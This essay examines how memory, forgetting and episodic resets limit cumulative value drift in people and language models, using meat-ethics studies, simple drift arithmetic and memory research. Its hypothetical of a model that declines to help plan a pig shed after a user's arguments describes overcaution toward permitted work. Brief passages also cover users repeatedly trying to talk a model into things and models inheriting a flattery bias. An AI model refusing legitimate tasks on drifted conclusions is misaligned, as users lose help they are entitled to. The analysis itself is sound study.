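# Memory limits, forgetting and reset as brakes on cumulative value drift

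## What has to persist for values to drift

Value drift is gradual change in what a person or an artificial system treats as worth pursuing, protecting or refusing, as shown in judgement and conduct. Drift is cumulative when each change starts from the result of earlier ones, so something has to persist from one change to the next. In people, memory preserves much of what earlier changes produced, though imperfectly. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, may have no lasting memory of its conversations, or only the memory its developers have added.

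*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) uses the example of a child whose early decision shapes later ones to argue that models with memory will change in a similar way. Suppose a girl of ten learns that meat comes from killed animals and stops eating it. At fifteen she reads about dairy farming and gives up milk too, because she already thinks animal suffering matters. At thirty she turns down a job with a firm that tests cosmetics on rabbits. Without the decision at ten, the later ones would probably have gone differently.

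Suppose a language model without lasting memory spends an hour discussing factory farming with a user. By the end, it has written that its duty to avoid harm extends to pigs, and it declines to help plan a larger pig shed. The user closes the conversation. When the next user asks for help with the same plan, the model helps, because it has started again from the same state as an hour earlier. An episode is a bounded stretch of activity, such as that conversation, and an episodic reset is the return to the same starting state when the episode ends. The model may have reasoned as well as the girl did, but its conclusion did not carry over to the next conversation.

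### Do intelligent agents revise their goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however clever or stupid it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on one island, or to make paperclips. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory that complicated motives require, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is.

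In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) used human moral change as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, at least where "intelligence" means general ability of the human kind. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and then act on the revised goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to think it a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon argued that an intellect far beyond the human one should be able to do the same, so anyone who expects it to keep a bizarre goal has to explain where this process would stop.

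Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the agent would usually stop short of revising its goal. The agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it has changed its goal, that standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always carry on making them. If it switched because ecosystems were worthier by some deeper measure, Häggström said, then paperclips were never its final goal. He allowed for special cases, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts a new goal. Bostrom lists several more, including one in which an agent has a reason to drop part of its goal because storing that part would use more resources than it is ever likely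 to justify.

This reply works best for an agent that has one definite goal and a clear view of it, and people are not much like that. Häggström himself attributes human flexibility to confusion about our final goals, which leads people to try one aim after another and leaves them open to social influence. Bostrom also suggests that people let their values drift partly because they do not know precisely what those values are. It is far from obvious that today's language models have a single clear goal either, so the reply is only weak grounds for expecting their values to stay the same.

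In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis but concedes that if people regularly change their final goals and a superintelligence would not, some difference between them must explain this. Dung offers two possible explanations. People's real final goals may be biological drives such as hunger, which they do not revise either. Or training may fix an AI system's goals through a process largely separate from its reasoning, while human goals and reasoning are more entangled.

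Memory is another candidate, which Dung does not mention. A person who overturns a moral view has often returned to the question many times, each time remembering the previous answer. The history of such changes is therefore evidence about intelligence combined with memory and with other people who argue back, and weaker evidence about intelligence alone. Likewise, if a model without lasting memory shows the same values across a million conversations, the reset may explain all of that constancy, so the result doesn't show whether the model would revise its values if it could build on its own conclusions. None of this refutes the thesis as Bostrom stated it, since a combination can be possible but rare.

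*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the starting point, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. It argues that the two come together in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

### Shifts, lasting changes and drift

Eating habits are useful for distinguishing cumulative drift from changes that only resemble it, because researchers can count people's meals as well as record their opinions.

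People can change what they say about their values without changing much else. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, asked students on three philosophy courses in California to read a ten-page argument against eating factory-farmed meat and to discuss it in a single class meeting, which for about half the groups began with a short film. Agreement that eating such meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Conduct moved too: meat featured in 30 per cent of campus food purchases before the class and 23 per cent afterwards, while a comparison group stayed at about 30. (The researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the students who took the class, so these figures are less secure than the ones for opinion.)

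However, students' opinions were only loosely linked to what they bought for lunch. After the class, 20 per cent of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, against 26 per cent for those who did not. Even among students who said they would give it up for a month, or eat it at most once a week, the figure was 17 per cent. Few if any became strict vegetarians. The questionnaires alone would have led readers to overestimate the change. A language model's statements about its own values call for the same caution, because they are also text it has produced, and they are weak evidence until someone compares them with what it does.

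A temporary shift can affect behaviour before it fades. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58 to about 54 per cent of their meal purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023) drew on more than 100,000 meal selections and found a lasting change, a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. Because the effect of similar information looked temporary in one analysis and lasting in another, a single follow-up is a poor guide to whether a shift is temporary or lasting.

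Outside experiments, lapses are common. The research organisation Faunalytics, using American survey data from 2014, reported that 84 per cent of vegetarians and vegans abandon the diet, and that 53 per cent of those who lapsed did so within a year. Health was the only motive for the diet that a majority of those who lapsed cited, so the figures are weak evidence of how long moral conclusions last. They do suggest that the girl who builds on her decision for twenty years is unusual.

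A change can also last without being cumulative. A student who eats slightly less meat for three years, for the one reason she heard at the start, has changed once. Cumulative change needs a second step that begins where the first one ended, as when the girl's view of meat led her to a view of milk. Researchers cannot detect such a step by counting meat purchases, however long they count. If a model is reset after every conversation, ten thousand conversations may each push it slightly towards some view, but the pushes never add up.

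It is sometimes hard to say whether a value itself has changed. *Motivations matter*, a study of the psychological health of vegetarians, cites interviews in which moral vegetarians said they changed their diet when they realised that eating meat conflicted with their values of compassion and environmental protection. By that account, their compassion stayed the same but extended to more animals. Bostrom similarly distinguishes revising our beliefs about our final goals from changing the goals themselves. His example of a change in goals is someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not even like children now. If conduct and judgement are the test, a person who now refuses to eat meat has changed her values, even if her underlying compassion is the same.

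Drift can improve values or worsen them. A child who discovers that lying gets her what she wants, and who builds on that discovery, is drifting just as the young vegetarian is. A reset erases both kinds of drift. The model that discussed pig farming loses its conclusion whether that conclusion was a moral insight or a mistake that a persistent user had talked it into.

### Where people and models keep what they have learned

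Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which is memory of particular events and their circumstances, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge that a person can hold without recalling how they learned it. (Episodic memory is unrelated to an episodic reset, despite the shared word.) The vegetarian may remember the afternoon when she asked where sausages come from, or she may have forgotten it and still know that pigs feel pain and that she is a vegetarian. Knowledge of one's own traits is also semantic memory, and it can help a value persist after the person has forgotten the event that led to it.

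*An Important Part of Who I am* examines what keeps people to their diets. One vegetarian wrote that recalling the ethical reasons "definitely keeps me on track", and another described respect for animals as part of their identity. A third mentioned guilt and disgust at eating meat, feelings that might well persist in someone who could no longer give the reasons. These are people's own accounts of why they persist, so they are only suggestive. The nearest human counterpart to a model that starts afresh each time is a person with anterograde amnesia, whose brain damage has left them severely unable to form lasting new memories.

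A language model can hold information in three places. The first is its weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training. They contain its general knowledge and its dispositions, including how it tends to answer moral questions. Using the model does not normally change them.

The context window is the text the model can use when producing its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The conclusion about pigs was in one of those replies, so the model could build on it for the rest of the conversation.

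External memory is text or other records that software keeps outside the weights and supplies to the model in later episodes. Retrieval is the step that selects stored records and places them in the context window. A record that is never retrieved has no effect on the model's output.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of systems that let models act over many steps, compares the context window to human working memory and borrows the episodic and semantic labels for stored records. A note that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February is episodic. "User prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is the semantic record that a system might distil from it. Du describes the whole process with two equations:

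$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the system receives an input $x_t$, reads what seems relevant from its memory $M_t$ (the function $R$), and chooses an action $a_t$ based on its current goals $g_t$. It then updates the memory (the function $U$) using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they stay fixed. An episodic reset returns $M$ to its starting value. Without a reset, each action helps determine what goes into memory, which in turn helps determine the next action. Cumulative drift requires this loop, and Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the memory for many steps.

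The loop can also lose information. When a history outgrows the context window, many systems use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary. Du describes a hypothetical assistant that handles 50 exchanges a day and has summarised its history at least three times by the end of a week. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly is the sort of rare detail that tends to vanish by the third summary. Repeated summaries could also preserve a moral verdict but drop its qualifications.

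Developers still have good reason to add memory. Du cites a test on linked tasks spread over several sessions, in which systems with active memory completed over 80 per cent of the tasks and systems that relied on a long context window alone completed about 45 per cent. As systems with memory spread, fewer models will begin every episode from the same state, and models will become more like people in that they keep some of their earlier conclusions and lose or distort the rest. It will then matter how much of a change in values passes from one episode to the next, how accurately it passes, and what pulls values back towards where they began.

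## How reset, decay and carry-over limit drift: a simple model

Simple arithmetic shows how much memory matters to drift. Let $x$ be how far a value has moved from its starting point, on an arbitrary scale. In the pig-farming conversation, $x$ could be the change in the model's reluctance to help with factory farming since the conversation began. Nobody can measure values this finely, so the numbers below only illustrate how the processes behave.

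### Random steps, steady pushes and a pull to baseline

Suppose each exchange in a conversation moves $x$ by a fixed amount $s$, up or down with equal probability. The steps partly cancel, and the average over many conversations stays at zero, but any single conversation tends to wander away from its start. Each independent step adds $s^2$ to the expected value of $x^2$. After $n$ steps the typical displacement, meaning the square root of the expected $x^2$, is therefore

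$$x_{\text{typical}} = s\sqrt{n}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, a thousand exchanges give a typical displacement of about 3.2, and it takes four thousand to double it.

Now suppose each exchange instead adds a constant push $m$ in one direction, perhaps because a user keeps arguing for the same conclusion. The displacement after $n$ exchanges is $nm$, which for $m = 0.1$ is 100 after a thousand exchanges. If exchanges add both random steps and a push, the displacement from the push exceeds the typical displacement from the random steps once $n$ exceeds $(s/m)^2$. For a push one tenth the size of the random steps, this happens after 100 exchanges, so over a long history a slight bias can matter more than much larger random steps.

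Both formulas assume that nothing draws the value back. Let $a$ be the share of the displacement that survives from one step to the next, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be random noise at step $t$, with an average of zero and a typical size of $s$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

If $a$ is between 0 and 1, the displacement no longer spreads for ever. Its variance $V$, the expected squared distance from the baseline, settles where the pull removes as much as the noise adds. That happens when $V = a^2V + s^2$, so

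$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-a^2}.$$

At $a = 0.9$ the typical displacement levels off at 2.3 times $s$, and at $a = 0.99$ at about 7 times $s$. Under a constant push $m$, the average displacement levels off at $m/(1-a)$, which is 1 when $m = 0.1$ and $a = 0.9$. At $a = 1$ there is no pull, and the displacement follows a random walk again.

Such a pull is plausible in people, since surveys suggest that attitudes often return to their earlier level. Developers can also create one by adding a training penalty that grows as a model's weights move away from their earlier values.

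### What a reset does

A pull acts at every step, whereas a reset leaves the process alone for a while and then returns it to the start in one move. Evans and Majumdar (2011), in *Diffusion with Stochastic Resetting*, worked out what this does to a diffusing particle, which is the continuous version of the random walk. The particle starts at $x_0$, and its variance grows by $2D$ per unit of time, where $D$ is the diffusion constant. At random moments, on average $r$ times per unit of time, it jumps back to $x_0$. Without the jumps, its spread would grow without limit, as the square root of time. With them, the probability of finding the particle at $x$ settles into a stationary distribution, one that no longer changes with time:

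$$p_{\text{st}}(x) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\,e^{-\alpha_0|x-x_0|}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sqrt{r/D}.$$

The length $1/\alpha_0$ is roughly how far the particle diffuses between jumps. The distribution settles because whatever happened before the last jump has no further effect. The formula is therefore an average over the possible times since that jump.

If each exchange adds a random step of 0.1 and resets come every 20 exchanges on average, then $D$ is 0.005 and $r$ is 0.05 per exchange. The typical displacement, $\sqrt{2D/r}$, is about 0.45, whether after a thousand exchanges or a million. Evans, Majumdar and Schehr (2019) show in their review *Stochastic Resetting and Applications* that the distribution still settles under a constant push in one direction, though it becomes lopsided around the reset point.

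Resets limit the typical displacement more firmly than the extremes. Evans and Majumdar also calculated the average time $T$ the particle takes to first reach a target at a distance $L$ from its starting point:

$$T = \frac{1}{r}\left(e^{\alpha_0 L} - 1\right).$$

Without resetting this average is infinite, because the particle can wander off in the wrong direction for an unlimited time. With resetting, a target five times as far away as $1/\alpha_0$ takes about 147 average episodes to reach, and one ten times as far away takes about 22,000. A popular chatbot can easily have that many conversations in a day. Some of them may well end far from the baseline even if every reset is complete, and a user who fails to talk a model into something can open a new conversation and try again. (The formula allows for episodes of any length. If every conversation stopped after 20 steps of 0.1, none could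 end more than 2 from the start.)

### When part of a shift carries over

Carry-over, $c$, is the share of a shift in one episode that remains when the next begins. A full reset means $c = 0$, and no reset means $c = 1$.

In a hypothetical example, a model has 50 conversations of 20 exchanges each, and every exchange pushes $x$ by 0.1 in the same direction, so each conversation adds 2. With a full reset between conversations, $x$ is 2 at the end of each one, but without any reset it reaches 100 by the end of the fiftieth.

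For anything in between, let $y_k$ be the displacement at the end of conversation $k$, with $y_0 = 0$. Then

$$y_k = c\,y_{k-1} + 2 = 2\,\frac{1-c^k}{1-c},$$

where the second form holds for any $c$ other than 1. When $c$ is below 1, $c^k$ shrinks towards zero and the displacement tends to $2/(1-c)$. At $c = 0.5$, for instance, the first conversation ends at 2. The second begins at 1 and ends at 3, the third begins at 1.5 and ends at 3.5, and later ones approach 4.

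| Carry-over $c$ | After 10 conversations | After 50 conversations | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 13.0 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 19.1 | 79.0 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 31.9 | about 2,330 | none |

Small differences in $c$ matter most when $c$ is close to 1. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 doubles the limit, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by ten. The limit also takes longer to detect when $c$ is close to 1. After 50 conversations at $c = 0.99$, the displacement would be 79 and still rising, so an observer could easily mistake it for unlimited drift.

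At $c = 1$ the displacement grows by 2 with every conversation and never levels off. When $c$ is above 1, shifts get larger between conversations and the total grows exponentially. This could happen if a system rewrote a tentative conclusion as a firm one between conversations, or if a person went over a grievance every night and felt it more strongly each time. A memory that only stored conclusions would not make shifts larger.

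Tal-Friedman, Roichman and Reuveni (2022), in *Diffusion with Partial Resetting*, solved the general version of this problem, in which each reset returns the particle only part of the way, from $x$ to $cx$. They found that under a steady push the average displacement levels off however weak the resets are, as long as $c$ is below 1. It settles at $(m/r)/(1-c)$, which with a push of 0.1 and a reset every 20 exchanges is again $2/(1-c)$. For purely random movement, the variance settles at $(2D/r)/(1-c^2)$.

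A carry-over of 0.9 multiplies the displacement from a steady push by ten, but the typical displacement from random movement by only about 2.3. A model whose memory carries over months of conversation with one persistent user is therefore likely to drift further than one whose memory comes from many users who disagree with each other.

The limit also depends on resetting to a fixed point. Tal-Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work on particles that jump back to one of their own previous positions. The movement of these particles stays bounded only if the weight on past positions falls off fast enough with time. A system that resumes work from its own saved notes may resemble these particles more than particles that always return to the same origin.

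### Why lossy memory can steer as well as slow

In the model so far, forgetting only makes shifts smaller. But someone who half-remembers a conclusion usually fills the gaps with whatever seems plausible to them, which can produce a different conclusion.

Researchers who study the evolution of language have a model of this called iterated learning, in which each learner learns from what the previous learner produced, as in the game of Chinese whispers. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner sees some data $d$, such as a few utterances, and works out how probable each hypothesis $h$ about the language now is:

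$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability the learner gives to $h$ before seeing any data. $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data if $h$ is true, and $P(d)$ is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner picks one hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities $P(h \mid d)$, then uses it to produce data for the next learner.

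Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds $h$ approaches the prior $P(h)$, whatever data the chain started with. The influence of the original data fades because only the first learner sees them, while every learner uses the prior. Once the learners' hypotheses follow the prior distribution, they continue to do so, because averaging $P(h \mid d)$ over the data that such learners produce gives back $P(h)$.

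In one of their examples, learners choose between two languages and give the first a prior probability of 0.6. The two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time, and each learner hears a single utterance. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, their formulas give the next learner a 36 per cent chance of acquiring the first language, the one after that 50 per cent, and the fifth 59 per cent. With each learner, the gap between this chance and the prior of 60 per cent shrinks to about two fifths of its previous size. This fraction works like $c$, except that the chain moves towards the prior instead of back to its starting point. If learners pass on more data, the chain still converges to the prior, but more slowly.

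Something similar could happen to a model that saves a short note after each conversation and reads it before the next. Suppose the note about pigs includes the verdict but not the argument. The model reconstructs an argument, drawing on dispositions in its weights, and then writes a new note. After enough rounds, those dispositions may influence the note more than the original conversation does, and the note may contain a view that no user ever argued for.

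The proof requires that all learners share the same prior and the same way of learning, that each learns from one predecessor, and that each knows how a speaker of a given language produces utterances. The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other. If it contains two hypotheses that no learner ever abandons, the starting point can determine which one the chain settles on.

The outcome also depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If each one adopts the most probable hypothesis, the first language in the example ends up with a share of about 95 per cent instead of 60. This happens for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent, so a slight initial leaning can become close to a certainty.

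Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction on chains of people, each of whom learned a mathematical relationship from the previous participant's answers. As predicted, the chains converged on the participants' own biases. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, the chains settled on straight, rising lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started from.

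Guo and colleagues ran a comparable chain with two fairly small language models. In each generation a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the next generation on them. Each generation's training started from the same original weights, so only the text carried over. One measure tracked how systematically the structure of sentences followed their meaning. When the chain started from ordinary text, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When it started from artificially regular text, the measure began at 0.52 and ended at 0.33, so the final values were nearly the same despite the different starting texts.

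The measure held up when the researchers kept the 70 per cent of passages that a larger model scored highest for conveying their content, but not when they kept a random 70 per cent.

This preprint reports very large effects from five runs per condition, and it concerns grammar, so it is weak evidence about values. It does suggest that restoring the weights each time does not by itself prevent change if a model's outputs reach the next generation. The proof also does not apply neatly to language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to find out what language models assume, cautions that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

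### Does divergence build up within a conversation?

The example of 50 conversations assumed that pushes within a conversation simply add up. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested the related assumption that models stray further from their instructions as a conversation goes on. They distinguish this "context drift" from departures from intended values, so their results are only indirect evidence about values.

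At each turn, they compared the tested model's probabilities for its next output with those of a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. If $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the tested model gives to output $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ is the reference model's, the divergence is

$$K_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly. In one eight-turn task, models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while receiving new instructions to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. The researchers tested three open models, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with and without reminders of the original goal.

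Each model's divergence fluctuated around a level and did not keep growing. In the customer task, reminders lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. A separate model scored how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4 with reminders.

Dongre and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a restoring force. They estimated it by fitting the turn-to-turn change in divergence to the equation $K_{t+1} - K_t = u + bK_t$, where $u$ and $b$ are constants. This is the earlier equation for a pull with a constant push added, where $a = 1 + b$. Three of their six estimates of $b$ lie within 0.05 of $-1$, so $a$ is close to zero and almost no divergence carries over from one turn to the next. But the same calculation would also give a $b$ of about $-1$ if divergence were random scatter around a fixed level, with no force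 acting on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that divergence did not build up than that anything pulled it back.

Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. One estimate of $b$ is $-2.44$, which, taken literally, means swings that grow with every turn. For the larger Llama model, the estimated resting level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The baseline divergence of the smaller Llama model is 5.8 in one table and 0.42 in another. Eight turns are also too few to rule out a slow drift.

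If a real pull operated within conversations, it would add to the effect of resets. At $a = 0.9$, only 12 per cent of an initial displacement survives 20 exchanges, so even a perfect memory between conversations would preserve little of it. But a saved note that stays in the context window can renew the push at every exchange.

### Jumps, many values and a shared starting point

The model treats change as a series of small steps, but some changes are sudden. With $c = 0.9$, a single jump of 10 fades to less than 1 after 22 conversations if there is only one baseline to return to, but there may be several. An attractor is a state that repeated changes tend towards from many starting points, and a large enough jump can move a person from the reach of one attractor into that of another. For example, a woman who gives up meat after seeing one shocking film may then make vegetarian friends and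 learn to cook without it. Her new surroundings keep the new value in place, as her old surroundings did for the previous one.

A single number also leaves out how values affect each other. Suppose a model's concern for pigs and its distrust of farmers each lose half their displacement between episodes, so either alone would fade, but each also adds 0.6 of its own displacement to the other. If both start at 1, both are at $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$ in the next episode, and they keep growing. Measuring the carry-over of each value separately could miss this. An average over a hundred values could also look stable while one of them drifted steadily.

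Finally, all these calculations measure distance from a starting point, which may be bad. If training made a model inclined to flatter users, every reset restores that inclination. Different people's biases can partly cancel out because their upbringings differ, but copies of one model all start with the same bias. In the example with a full reset, all 50 conversations still end at 2, in the same direction, so 50 users may receive the same slanted advice. If the developer then trains the next version on those conversations, that version may start with part of the shift.

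## How human memory both carries and limits value change

Whether a change in a person's values lasts depends on which part of their experience they notice, how much of that they later recall, and how they fit it into their picture of who they are. The change can fade or alter at any of these stages. Memory experiments give some idea of how this happens, and long-term surveys of the same adults show how much of the change lasts.

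### From an event to a life story

In an influential paper, *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System*, Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000) describe autobiographical memories as temporary constructions that a person assembles when needed, using a store of knowledge about their own life and the current goals of the "working self". According to Crane, Goddard and Pring (2009), the store has several levels, which include whole periods of life ("when I was at college"), general events (attending lectures) and details of single events (the first lecture). For the girl who gave up meat at ten, the period might be her last years at primary school, the general events her family's arguments over Sunday lunch, and the single event the afternoon when she asked where sausages come from.

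Her goals affect what she stores in memory and what she later retrieves. At thirty, deciding whether to take the job with the cosmetics firm, she is more likely to think of the arguments in which she defended animals than of the bacon sandwich she ate at fourteen. If she badly wanted the job, the sandwich might come to mind first. Selective recall therefore helps her existing values last, but it can equally help a new goal once she has started to adopt it.

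Conway and Loveday, in *Remembering, imagining, false memories & personal meanings*, argue that all memories are to some degree false and that their main role is to generate personal meaning. A partly false memory can still be right about a change in values. A woman can misremember the weather, the room and the exact words, but correctly remember that she decided that day to stop eating meat. Memory errors matter most for value drift when they are biased in one direction.

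The psychologist Dan McAdams calls the largest of these constructions narrative identity. He and Kate McLean describe it in *Narrative Identity* (2013) as an evolving life story that joins a reconstructed past to an imagined future and gives a person's life some unity and purpose. A woman who sees herself as having stood up for animals since childhood has a reason to turn the job down besides concern for the rabbits, because accepting it would conflict with her life story.

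### Does an ethical life need a story?

Several philosophers argue that living well requires understanding one's life as a story. Alasdair MacIntyre holds that the unity of a life is the unity of a narrative quest, and Charles Taylor that we must understand our lives as an unfolding story to place ourselves in relation to the good. Marya Schechtman argues that a person needs an explicit narrative of their life to develop fully as a person. If they are right, someone who lost that story would lose something their values depend on.

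The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, quotes all three and disagrees with them. He rejects the psychological claim that people normally experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they ought to. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, naturally think of their present self as having existed in the distant past and continuing into the distant future. Others, whom he calls Episodic, do not. His term is unrelated to episodic memory or episodic resets, and an Episodic person can have a good memory. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and the water rushing up to meet him, but has no sense that this happened to the self who is now remembering it.

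Strawson argues that the past can shape people without their recalling it. A musician's playing draws on years of practice, even if the musician remembers none of the sessions, and Strawson thinks ethical development works the same way. He cites Montaigne, who complained of a grotesquely bad memory and was famous for his friendship with Étienne de La Boétie. He also quotes the Earl of Shaftesbury, who did not mind losing his self every hour as long as he kept his "opinion", which Strawson takes to mean his outlook and moral character.

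He adds that telling one's story can do harm. Citing neurophysiological research, he writes that each conscious recall of an event alters the memory, so the people who narrate their lives most are likely to move furthest from the truth. He concedes that a story can be true, since a person may detect a real pattern in their life.

Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, agrees that many claims about the narrative character of the self are overstated. Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson's view limits the narrative thesis without offering a valid alternative. Strawson also offers little evidence that Episodic people live well. He relies largely on his own experience, his friends and a list of writers, even though he accuses his opponents of generalising from their own cases.

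The musician is still good evidence that a value can outlast the memory of how it formed. The girl's view of animals could likewise outlast her memory of forming it, but she knows from that memory that she once thought differently. Without it, she could keep changing for decades with little idea of how much she had changed.

### Remembering old views as closer to new ones

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described what happened when English readers tried to recall a Native American tale called "The War of the Ghosts". Some recalled it several times over weeks or months. In other experiments, which he called serial reproduction, each person recalled the previous person's version, as in the iterated-learning chains that later researchers analysed mathematically. The story became shorter and more conventional. People changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing,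 and they left out the supernatural parts or gave them ordinary explanations. Where memory failed, they filled the gaps with what they expected a story to contain.

People also fill gaps in their memory of their past opinions, often with their present ones. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked American high-school students about many social issues, including bussing children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed bussing in small groups, each with a confederate of the researchers who had prepared persuasive arguments against the group's view. Many students changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and warned them that the answers would be checked. Students who had opposed bussing remembered being much more favourable to it than they had been,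 while those who had supported it remembered being, on the whole, against it. A control group without the discussion recalled their answers accurately.

The same thing seems to happen over years. In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), Gregory Markus studied Americans who had stated their political views in 1973 and tried to recall them in 1982. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to the views they had stated in 1973.

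Michael Ross (1989), in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories*, proposed that people work out their past attitudes by starting from what they think now, then adjusting according to whether they believe such attitudes change. Most people expect their political and moral attitudes to be stable, so they adjust too little. But someone who expects change can adjust too much. In an earlier experiment by Ross and a colleague, students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, although the course had not improved their grades. By the same reasoning, a new vegetarian might remember her earlier self as more callous than she was.

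Strawson notes that, on Ross's view, memory revision that looks self-serving may come only from a concern for consistency, not from a need to protect self-esteem. Strawson gives the example of John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes of the conversations later showed that Dean had been right about each person's basic position but wrong about exactly what they had said. Strawson sees no reason to think that vanity explains the mistakes.

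### Forgetting one's own wrongdoing

Vanity may matter more when people remember behaving badly. Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino (2016), in *Memories of Unethical Actions Become Obfuscated over Time*, reported nine studies with 2,109 participants. People's memories of their own unethical acts became less clear and vivid than their memories of ethical acts, or of other good and bad experiences. They called this effect unethical amnesia and reported that it made people more likely to act dishonestly again. If so, forgetting would help a small lapse grow into a habit.

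The finding is not secure. Matthew Stanley, Brenda Yang and Felipe De Brigard (2018), in *No Evidence for Unethical Amnesia for Imagined Actions*, tried to replicate the part of the work in which participants imagined themselves acting unethically, and found no such effect. Their result leaves open what happens with real misdeeds. (Harvard has since found research misconduct in four other papers by Gino, which she denies.)

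*Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions*, by Ryan Carlson, Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2020), provides better evidence. In five experiments with 3,190 participants, people divided money between themselves and someone else and later tried to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. The error occurred mainly among people who had given less than they considered fair, and it disappeared when people did not feel responsible for the unfair division.

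This kind of forgetting could protect a value. Someone who gives too little but remembers giving more keeps both the standard and the belief that they live by it. If they remembered accurately, they might give more next time or decide that fairness matters less to them than they had thought. The experiments measured memory but not later standards, so we can't infer from them which is more likely.

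### Does forgetting slow drift or hide it?

Forgetting could slow value drift by removing what later changes would have built on. A man who is persuaded by an article about prisons but forgets its argument within a month may return to his old opinion, or he may keep the new one without remembering why. The effect of forgetting on drift therefore depends on how much a value relies on remembered reasons.

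Forgetting could also make drift easier, because people often resist a change when they notice that it contradicts what they used to think. Suppose a man's view moves one point every two years on a ten-point scale, and he would be alarmed to find it more than three points from where it started. With an accurate memory, he would notice in the seventh or eighth year. If he always remembers his original view as one point from his present one, he will never be alarmed, however far his view moves.

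The bussing experiment fits this second account but does not establish it. The students misremembered their old views after they had changed their minds, so the error cannot have caused the change. To test whether a false belief about one's earlier view affects later views, researchers have to create the false belief first.

In a study of choice blindness, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a conjuring trick to reverse two of the statements after participants had answered. When participants went back over the survey, their answers appeared to support the opposite of what they had endorsed a few minutes before. Sixty-nine per cent of them missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the position they had not taken.

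In the first experiment of *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 participants had given to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those also asked to give arguments for the answers. A second experiment with 232 participants produced the same results.

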